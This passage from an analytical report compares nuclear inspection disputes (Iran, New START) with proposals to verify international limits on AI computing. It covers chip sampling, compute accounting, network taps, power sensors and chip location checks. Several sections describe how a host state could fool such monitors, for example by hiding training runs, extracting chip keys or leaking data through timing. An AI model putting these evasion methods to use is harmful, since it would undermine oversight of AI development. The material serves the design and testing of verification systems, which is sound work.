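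Najafi argues that Iran hasn't suspended anything and is unable to perform its obligations, which seems inconsistent with the law of July 2025. He relies on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover obligations that have become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He also points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and says that Iran can't be required to provide access that was too dangerous for them.

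Both articles are narrow. Article 61 covers the permanent loss or destruction of something indispensable to the treaty, and a temporary impossibility excuses a state only while it lasts. Under Article 62, the change must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transform what they still have to do. Hungary used both articles to justify abandoning a treaty on dams along the Danube, but the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1997.

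Iran has a reasonable case for keeping inspectors out of a collapsed tunnel or away from a site during air raids. Its case is weaker for withholding the location of the Isfahan plant or the written report that its agreement requires after such events. It had also admitted inspectors to nearly all its undamaged sites while complaining of the same threats.

Najafi also says that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material in Iran. That doesn't answer the complaint, because Article 19 of Iran's agreement lets the Board act when the agency can't verify that there has been no diversion.

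Iran's security argument is better than its legal one. A report that gives the location of the enriched uranium could also serve as a list of targets. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and Iran cited the offer when it asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Iran has also complained that in May 2025 two inspectors took pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency called this an oversight, returned the pages, and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The United States bombed Fordow a month later. There is no evidence that the pages played any part in the bombing, but Iran withdrew the two inspectors' accreditation.

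In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host fears that openness will help a rival in some future conflict. Iran has been attacked twice, and one of the governments demanding access is threatening to attack again. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western powers acknowledge that safety concerns have affected inspections, but say there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. This addresses the danger of radiation or falling concrete, but Iran's main fear is another air strike.

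Still, accepting Iran's argument would seriously weaken every other safeguards agreement. A state could stop inspections whenever an enemy threatened it, which is also when other governments most need to know what it is doing. A state building a bomb would be especially likely to attract such threats.

### Russia and New START

Russia used a similar argument about New START, the treaty under which American and Russian inspectors had counted each other's deployed warheads. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In January 2023 the United States declared the refusal a violation, and on 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help, and that it made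 no sense to admit Americans to them.

The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas, but Russia did not resume participation.

Knowledge of Russia's forces faded more slowly than knowledge of Iran's uranium. Satellites could still show how many silos, submarines and bombers Russia had, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and nobody could check later changes on site.

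The United States could tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a verification gap in Iran, because it could load more of its own stored warheads if Russia did. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if Washington did too, but he didn't offer to resume inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

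### What the inspecting side can do

| Response | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | North Korea, 1993 | It stayed in the NPT for almost another decade, but never allowed the special inspection |
| | Iran, 2006 | UN sanctions, and a deal nine years later |
| | Iran, 2026 | No wider access by late November |
| Return of UN sanctions | Iran, 2025 | Iran cancelled the Cairo understanding |
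| Withholding one's own cooperation | Russia, 2023 | No inspections before the treaty expired |
| Air strikes | Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Badly damaged enrichment plants, and no inspections of them |
| A bargain | North Korea, 1994 | An eight-year monitored freeze on its plutonium plants |
| | Iran, 2015 | Wider access for about five years |

Only the bargains brought inspectors wider access that lasted for years. But they don't deserve all the credit, since pressure came first in both cases and probably helped produce the deal. The bargains were also incomplete. The Agreed Framework postponed the inspection that had started the dispute and did not prevent North Korea from working on uranium enrichment elsewhere. Either side could also end the bargain quickly. Eight years of monitoring at Yongbyon gave other governments clear warning when North Korea broke the seals, but no means of stopping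 what came next.

The effect of a referral depends on what the UN Security Council's permanent members want. After the Board referred Iran in 2006, Russia and China voted for sanctions. This time they opposed the referral itself, and FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, doesn't expect them to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). At a Council meeting transcribed in *Non-proliferation*, Russia objected even to holding a briefing on Iran, and China maintained that the Council's work on the issue had ended in October 2025. The referral puts the violation on record and may help governments justify sanctions of their own.

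The strikes on Iran destroyed equipment, which inspectors can't do. All three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025 were destroyed or badly damaged, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its bombed sites. But the strikes also ended the monthly checks on Iran's enriched uranium. Iran is further from a bomb than it was before the attacks if most of that uranium is under rubble, but it may be closer if it has moved a few dozen kilograms to a small secret plant, and other governments now have less chance of noticing.

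The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring its inspectors back. Iran could first admit them to an undamaged site in Tehran, for example, which would expose little that the agency hasn't already seen. More pressure could have the opposite effect. Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership on 12 November to consider leaving the NPT, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *AP*. Leaving the treaty would end Iran's safeguards agreement.

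## Inspecting AI data centres and the devices that could replace inspectors

Inspectors who regain access to an Iranian enrichment plant can weigh the uranium, but counting the chips in an AI data centre doesn't show how they were used. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips computed, and most of it is in the host's records and machines.

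*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' task into testing two claims. The first is that the host described its declared computing accurately. Inspectors check that a model came from the declared data and code, and that it has whatever properties the agreement requires, such as a certain score on a safety test. The second is that no large computing, meaning thousands of chips working for months, went undeclared. To test this, inspectors have to account for the time of all the chips in known data centres and rule out hidden data centres using the satellites, sales records and informants discussed earlier.

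### Six layers of evidence

The same paper proposes six largely independent ways of getting this evidence, which it calls layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, either taps on network cables or sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance alone, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

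Only the intelligence agencies can work without the host's permission. The table covers the other layers, along with two methods that support them.

| Method | What the host must permit | What outsiders might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Entry, a list of chips, cameras | The site's size, layout and weak points | Possible now, but takes a lot of labour |
| Security features in chips | Use of these chips, and reports from them | Little if the chip is sound, and models and data if it isn't | Some are in commercial use, but not secure against a major power |
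| Network taps | Devices on its cables, and people or sensors to guard them | Everything on the cable, unless the tap releases only codes | Pilots under construction |
| Power sensors | Meters on its servers | When the site is busy, and perhaps with what | Laboratory experiments |
| Re-running declared work | Use of its models, data and code in a secure cluster | Its most valuable secrets, if the cluster leaks | Partly shown in experiments, but needs clusters both sides trust |
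| Staff interviews | Meetings with its engineers | Whatever the engineers know | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Whistleblower channels | A safe way for staff to report | Whatever the informant passes on | Possible now, with uncertain results |

According to the paper, states could get round the chip features and external devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. Harack and his co-authors also think nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, though they expect five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve fast, and the agreement covers even military and intelligence computing. An agreement that left out military computing might be verifiable sooner.

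### Counting and testing the chips

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because they think physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their report says this could start almost immediately. The high-tech alternative is a chip that proves its own location, but a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

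*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", although visits can't provide continuous monitoring. According to a study of AI auditing that it cites, the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore count chips now, but they would find it much harder to show that nobody had tampered with them.

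Tampering matters because a host might alter some chips so that they do more work than they report. Inspectors can't take apart every chip at a large site, so they would have to test a sample. If the host has altered a share f of the chips, the inspectors pick n at random, and the test always recognises an altered chip, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are altered and inspectors test 300, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Testing 300 chips works almost as well at a site with a million chips as at one with 10,000. But the result depends on the host having no influence over which chips the inspectors test, as the next table shows for a sample of 300.

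| What the host has done | Chance of finding an altered chip |
|---|---|
| Altered 1 percent | 95 percent |
| Altered 1 percent, in a way the test misses half the time | 78 percent |
| Altered 1 percent, then swapped out four-fifths of those before the visit | 45 percent |
| Altered 0.1 percent | 26 percent |
| Altered 1 percent, all in a hall that inspectors may not enter | 0 |

To choose chips at random, the two sides could each write down a secret number, reveal the numbers at the same time, and use the sum to pick serial numbers from the site's inventory. The host would then have to stop moving equipment, as hosts did under the INF Treaty once inspectors had named a site, and take the inspectors to the chosen chips even if some were in a room used by the army. It would also have to give them a complete inventory, since a chip missing from the list can't be selected.

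Finding 1 percent may not be enough at the largest sites. OpenAI's Abilene site has roughly 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. If each were a single chip, 1 percent would be more than 10,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 144 days at the speed used in the earlier examples. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 81 chips for six months, and inspectors would have to test about 37,000 of the site's chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 81.

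Physical access is therefore a good substitute for verification technology in locating chips, but a worse one in determining what they are being used for, because inspectors can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it. They could learn more by reading the site's code and logs, but the host would then have to disclose secrets to make up for immature technology.

### Accounting for the chips' time

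Inspectors can check for undeclared work through what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The host keeps a register of every job its chips do, inspectors verify the register, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify the jobs that used 95 percent of that time, the remaining 360,000 hours are enough for about 10²⁴ operations. The method therefore couldn't verify a treaty that banned training runs of that size, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than 80 years at the same rate.

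Power sensors could narrow the gap, because chips draw different amounts of current for different kinds of work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers describes a program by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from measurements such as a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on the chip. A cheat would try to disguise the training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) sets up this situation on an Nvidia H200 chip, with bursts of training hidden in the declared work of serving users.

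But a power meter has a basic weakness, because energy is only a rough guide to the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a worst-case upper bound on what a host could hide from a meter, and considers further checks and assumptions that would lower it. One check is to re-run the declared work elsewhere and measure the energy it takes. But that energy also depends on the particular chips, their low-level software and the cooling, which will differ between the two sites. The host also chooses the number format and data for any hidden work, and the meter can't identify either.

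Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting network connections. During training, chips constantly exchange model updates. For a model of 100 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, a full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let a host connect, say, 128 chips to each other with fast cables and allow only a slow connection to everything else. The host could use the group to answer customers' questions but couldn't easily use it in a big training run. This method would expose few secrets, since inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code.

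It works better for high limits than for low ones, because 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about 113 days. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. In another of the papers that MIRI summarises, Rahman simulated training on groups of chips too small for regulators to track, and found that less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10²⁶ operations. Few companies would choose to train this way, but a government trying to evade a treaty could afford it.

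### Re-running the work inside the host's building

The most direct test of a declared job is to repeat part of it with the same model, data and code, and compare the results. It is also the most dangerous test for the host, which has to hand over the model, data and code and so risks their theft. Harack and his co-authors propose installing single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and running the sensitive calculations in a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

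Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, tries to avoid moving the evidence at all. His system relies on hashes, short codes calculated from data. A hash changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original. The system would work as follows:

1. A tap on the cable to a group of AI servers copies everything that goes in or out.
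2. The tap calculates hashes of this traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The host makes the same calculation to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The host stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each part of it was.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
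5. There, one computer trusted by each side checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the work and judges whether the agreement allows it.
6. If the two computers agree, their verdict leaves the building. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for altered chips. If 1 percent of the host's records are false, 300 random checks will probably catch one. Cankaya argues that this makes cheating much harder than ordinary hacking, because a hacker can fail many times, while a state that wants to stay in an agreement has to succeed every time.

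Re-running a calculation can give a slightly different answer. AI chips round off as they add up long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. If an auditor accepts approximate matches, a host can blame rounding for any mismatch, and a cheat could hide messages in the small differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya shows that an auditor who knows the details of the original hardware and software can reproduce a trained model's outputs exactly, even on a different type of chip. Hosts can then no longer blame rounding for mismatches in work such as answering questions. For training, inspectors also need a way to recognise code and data that a host has designed to fool a partial re-run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved problem.

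False alarms would be another difficulty. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so if one check in a million failed by accident, there would be several unexplained failures every day. Treating each as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but a host that could dismiss them all as glitches could cheat. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that would eventually establish whether a failure was an error or a lie, but he hasn't yet worked out the steps.

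### Asking the people who work there

Engineers know what they are training, and talking to them requires no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and also covers the detection of secret projects. MIRI's summary identifies whistleblower protection as the easiest place to start.

Whether insider reporting would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government could also choose people whose families would suffer if they talked, in which case even 18 percent would be an overestimate.

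The host's promise not to punish informants is the essential permission, and the hardest for outsiders to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that reporting programmes be confidential and cover only violations of the agreement, which would also give companies some protection against staff revealing trade secrets. In interviews, the inspectors choose the questions, so an engineer could reveal in an hour a method that took years to develop. Companies would want a representative in the room, as hosts have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an engineer is less likely to admit a violation with a company representative present. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them.

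### Do devices reduce the need for consent?

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. If so, hosts would have one less reason to refuse, but they would still have to let somebody install the devices, accept their manufacturer, and leave them running.

Installing a monitoring device may require access to more of the data centre than the servers it monitors. Cankaya designed his system for existing servers and wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth. But he also assumes that somebody continuously watches the cabling, the outside perimeter, who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and that the verifier installs sensors to detect suspicious radio signals or sounds. He leaves open whether cameras and sensors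 are enough or guards are also needed. With guards, the arrangement would resemble the American compound at Votkinsk, except that the monitors would be inside the facility instead of at its gate.

Choosing a supplier is harder still. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the layout, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust monitoring chips designed in each other's countries. Cankaya therefore avoids any chip that both sides have to trust. Each side uses its own, and the parts that control where information flows are simple pieces of glass fibre that either side can examine. Security features inside AI chips don't avoid the problem, because the host has to rely on the company that made them.

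A recent pilot shows how difficult inspection is even between partners. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing group, took part in a test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model using confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and signs a statement of what software it is running. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), removing all of Google's proprietary code from the test was too much work, so nobody could inspect everything that ran. Google's own services also signed and checked the chip's statement. The protection slowed computing by less than 5 percent, by Nvidia's measurements, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. AVERI knowingly accepted these compromises, but a rival government probably wouldn't accept a signature from the company it was checking.

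Hosts may also worry about a device that can do more than watch. If a chip can detect forbidden work, its designers could also make it shut down, and a foreign government might then be able to switch off a host's AI in a crisis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action. That reduces the danger, but a host could still lose the use of its computers if enough of the other parties approved a shutdown over its objection.

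The last permission is to keep a device running, and the host can withdraw it on any day. A tap has an advantage over the cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops, because it sends its hashes out of the building as it makes them, so the verifier knows immediately if it stops. The host also can't rewrite old records, since they would no longer match the hashes. But the host still holds the traffic itself, much as Iran held the camera recordings, and if it refuses to produce the traffic, the verifier has only years of hashes that it can't read.

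Devices change when the host has to consent more than how much consent is needed. The host makes one very large decision at the start, and fewer small ones about visas, rooms and dates. A government might prefer this because no foreign team would arrive at an awkward moment, but others would notice its later refusals more easily. No member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever requested a challenge inspection, and a similar arrangement could help with this problem. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes that unusual readings of computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. The host would still have to let the inspectors in, and frequent false alarms would give it a good argument for refusing.

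### MIRI's draft treaty

The most demanding use of these methods is in a treaty drafted at MIRI, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

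The treaty would also gather the world's AI chips in monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, informants and challenge inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored sites, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that would allow more kinds of permitted work with fewer inspections. The treaty would thus apply Scher and Thiergart's idea of substituting devices for inspectors once the devices are ready.

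The 16-chip limit can't enforce the training limits alone. Sixteen H100s at the speed used above would pass 10²² operations in about nine days, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could do work that requires approval. Six such clusters, for about $3 million, could pass 10²⁴ in five months if working over the internet didn't reduce their efficiency. In practice it would reduce it substantially, but a patient government could add more clusters. The treaty therefore depends on chip tracking and informants as well as monitored sites. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these let developers do more with the same number of operations.

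Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once the United States and China have. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and the means to make them. If these failed, the coalition would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence. They argue at the start of the draft that a determined coalition could bring other developers in or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

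Most countries would be consenting under pressure, to terms set largely by the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council that would govern the treaty. The proposal gives few parties a say in changes so that the system stays flexible. A threat to cut off chips is more credible than most sanctions, since a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. But Iraq and Syria both accepted inspectors under threat and still hid weapons from them, and 16 chips are much easier to hide than a missile. If the coalition used force, it might also lose its existing access, as inspectors did in Iran.

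China and the United States would be in a different position because neither could force the other to join or stay. Each would check the other largely through its own efforts, which the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They offer a staged version, which would let the two governments learn how much each is willing to show before either relies on that access.

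### Better analysis and more secrets

Daley thinks that improving the technology could make these two governments less willing to agree. A host that expects better software to extract more secrets from its data will restrict what it releases. The other side is then less sure that the host is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it requires more access, which gives the host more reason to fear spying, and better AI speeds up this cycle.

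People working on minimal disclosure would reply that Daley is right if the inspecting state receives raw power readings or chip logs, but that better software has very little to analyse if the state receives only the word "compliant".

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies this to questions that are hard to express as mathematics, such as whether a program does what its makers claim. An AI model acts as the auditor inside a protected part of a computer. It reads the confidential files, answers the verifier's questions and signs the answers, and the files stay where they are. The system also limits the number of questions, so the verifier can extract at most about 80 bits of information per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. The 100-billion-number model in the earlier example takes up 1.6 trillion bits, which is far too much to steal this way.

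Eighty bits are still enough to reveal whether a site does military work, and roughly when. After 1,000 sessions, the verifier could have 80,000 bits, or several pages of text. The system also relies on the protected computer, which again raises the question of who made it, and a dishonest host might write its files to mislead the AI that reads them. Cankaya's system addresses some smaller leaks. The host relays each message through its own equipment at irregular times, so that the verifier's device can't signal through its timing. A device could still leak one bit each time it failed on purpose, so he would limit the number of failures.

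Minimal disclosure is a good answer to part of Daley's argument because it can limit what information leaves through the agreed channel. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, it reduces the leak without giving up much detection. In the worked example, halving the leak was enough to make an agreement possible. But Daley points out that minimal disclosure can't stop the other state from combining the answers with satellite images and intercepted messages. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but thinks it is still a guess whether these results would hold for a whole system facing a hostile government.

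Experiments could reduce the guesswork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* called for pilots and for teams that try to break the proposed systems, and some of this work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes a tap that also removes hidden messages from the traffic before hashing it. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

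Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring systems and another attacks them. The builders have to detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an agreed level, and estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent. At the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example, a 10 percent error could conceal about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a month, twice the limit in MIRI's treaty. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

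The companies and researchers running these tests want the technology to work, as the Swiss hosts at Menzingen did. Daley would like government agencies, AI developers, chip makers and independent scientists to run tests too, starting before any negotiations harden each side's position. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty. He doesn't think there is that much time for AI, and proposes short rounds of testing that the two sides could begin separately.

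## Checking AI chips on another state's soil

Some governments already let foreign officials inspect advanced technology on their territory under export controls rather than a treaty. A government that can block an export can offer to allow it in exchange for permission to check where the product ends up.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, including AI chips. In an end-use check, its officials visit a foreign buyer to see where an item is and how the buyer uses it. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of all the checks.

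### Visits to buyers in China

American officials can't visit a Chinese buyer without the Chinese government's agreement, which for years was hard to get. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that China had frustrated American teams trying to check on computers and other controlled goods. In October 2004, Kenneth Juster, then the Commerce Department's under secretary, told reporters that visits had become more routine.

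The change followed an April 2004 exchange of letters between Juster and a Chinese vice minister of commerce, which set out procedures for visits and a way to discuss disputes. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that year that the letters had resolved a longstanding problem. But the Commerce Department had also praised Chinese cooperation in about 2000, when most checks concerned high-performance computers, and Juster was now describing those years as a time of obstruction, so his own optimism may also have been overstated.

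China's commerce ministry is also involved before the sale. Under the American rules of 2007, an exporter needs a statement about the buyer from the ministry for most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Exporting Commercial Goods And Technology To China*. The threshold was $5,000 for some cameras and computers. A server with eight advanced AI chips costs several times $50,000, so the ministry first vouches for the buyer and later decides whether the Americans may check in person.

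### Two periods of 60 days

In October 2022 BIS attached a penalty to delay by the host government. The penalty falls on the buyer, in two steps:

1. BIS asks for a check. If the host's inaction prevents it for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on its Unverified List. A seller must then get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping even goods that need no licence, and must file an electronic record of each shipment.
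2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS moves to put the buyer on the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence, which BIS rarely grants. Companies on that list received only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025.

The second step may not be automatic, since Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes it as the start of a process among several American agencies. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October 2022, the day of the announcement, and ended on 6 December.

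On the same day, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine. BIS said it added the 31 because it could not complete checks on them "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). One was YMTC, a state-owned company that is China's largest maker of flash memory. The restrictions apply whether the company or its government was at fault (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*).

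That may be unfair to a company that would have welcomed the visit, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its own government. It also avoids a problem the United States had with Iraq, where officials had to decide whether a refusal meant guilt, because BIS only has to establish that nobody has checked.

The policy seems to have worked quickly. When BIS added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List that December, it removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Most of these checks would have needed Beijing's cooperation. But the number doesn't show how many requests were still waiting, and a government that arranges the visits can schedule its least sensitive companies first. Cooperation also didn't guarantee access to American goods. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List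 the same month because it feared YMTC would pass technology to other restricted Chinese companies.

Threats worked far less well in Iraq and Iran, partly because the host had more at stake. A visit to a Chinese factory that bought American machines, by contrast, reveals little about how to attack China. Allowing the visit also brings a specific reward, because the company can keep buying the machines. The approach would probably work less well at a military data centre, where China has more to hide and an American visitor could learn what the chips are for.

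It also depends on the buyer wanting American goods, because a company that has stopped buying from the United States loses little by going on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind.

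China can also put pressure on the companies that do the checking. Shortly before a summit planned for mid-December 2026, the State Department and two other American agencies warned that companies obeying American export controls could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that the warning also covered companies that verify their supply chains, and possible limits on executives' travel into and out of China. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and said the rules weren't aimed at any one country. If the American reading is right, China could punish a seller for asking the questions that American law requires.

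### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

An end-use check shows where the chips are only on the day of the visit. A chip that reports its own location could be checked every hour without the host state having to admit an inspector. The usual proposal is to time the chip's replies to a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

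A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in ordinary optical fibre. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia nearest Singapore, and the server is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese territory that could hold a large data centre is Hainan, an island about 2,000 kilometres away.

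| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Farthest by any route | Could it be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| 18 milliseconds | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Processing time and indirect cable routes add to the delay, so the chip is usually closer than the maximum distance the delay allows. A cheater can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast answer proves that whatever holds the key is nearby. A slow answer proves very little, because the chip may be in China or in Johor behind a congested network.

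A smuggler can't hide a chip's move to Shenzhen by leaving a relay in Johor to forward the server's requests. The signal would have to travel about 2,600 kilometres each way, and the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. The smuggler would instead have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. If every chip has its own key, moving 10,000 chips means extracting 10,000 keys, unless someone finds a flaw common to all the chips. That would be expensive for a dealer but perhaps not for a government.

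Refusing a check is much easier than cheating on one. The owner can disconnect the chip from the internet, as military users often would anyway, or the host can block messages to the server. The seller's government then knows only that the chip has stopped responding. It can block further sales to the owner, but it can't take back chips already sold. Chips could be designed to stop working if they miss too many checks, but that would bring back the danger of a remote shutdown.

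### The quarrel over back doors

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. As introduced, it would require advanced AI chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would also have to report evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill did not specify a verification technique or require a remote shutdown, though it would require the government to study further security mechanisms.

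China objected within weeks. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed to meet American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers.

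There was no public evidence of a back door in the H20. But China's concern about future chips was reasonable, because a buyer can't easily confirm that a feature responding to a foreign server does nothing else. A location check needs only a key and a short reply, which outside engineers could examine. But if the maker can later change the chip's software remotely, their findings may soon be out of date.

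In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it. An honest company might install it to keep track of its equipment, and the records could help show that it had not resold any chips. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so voluntary software is mainly useful for clearing honest companies. It could still narrow the search for smuggled chips if most legitimate buyers used it.

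Distrust of American chip features may be one reason for weak demand for the H200, along with Beijing's wish to support its own chip makers. President Trump has acknowledged that American leverage is limited. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he wanted to sell China only older chips but said China would make its own if it couldn't buy them.

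### Renting chips in a third country

A location check can't catch a Chinese company that uses American chips remotely. If the company rents a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia. To find out who is using the chips, someone has to see the operator's customer records, which are under Malaysian jurisdiction.

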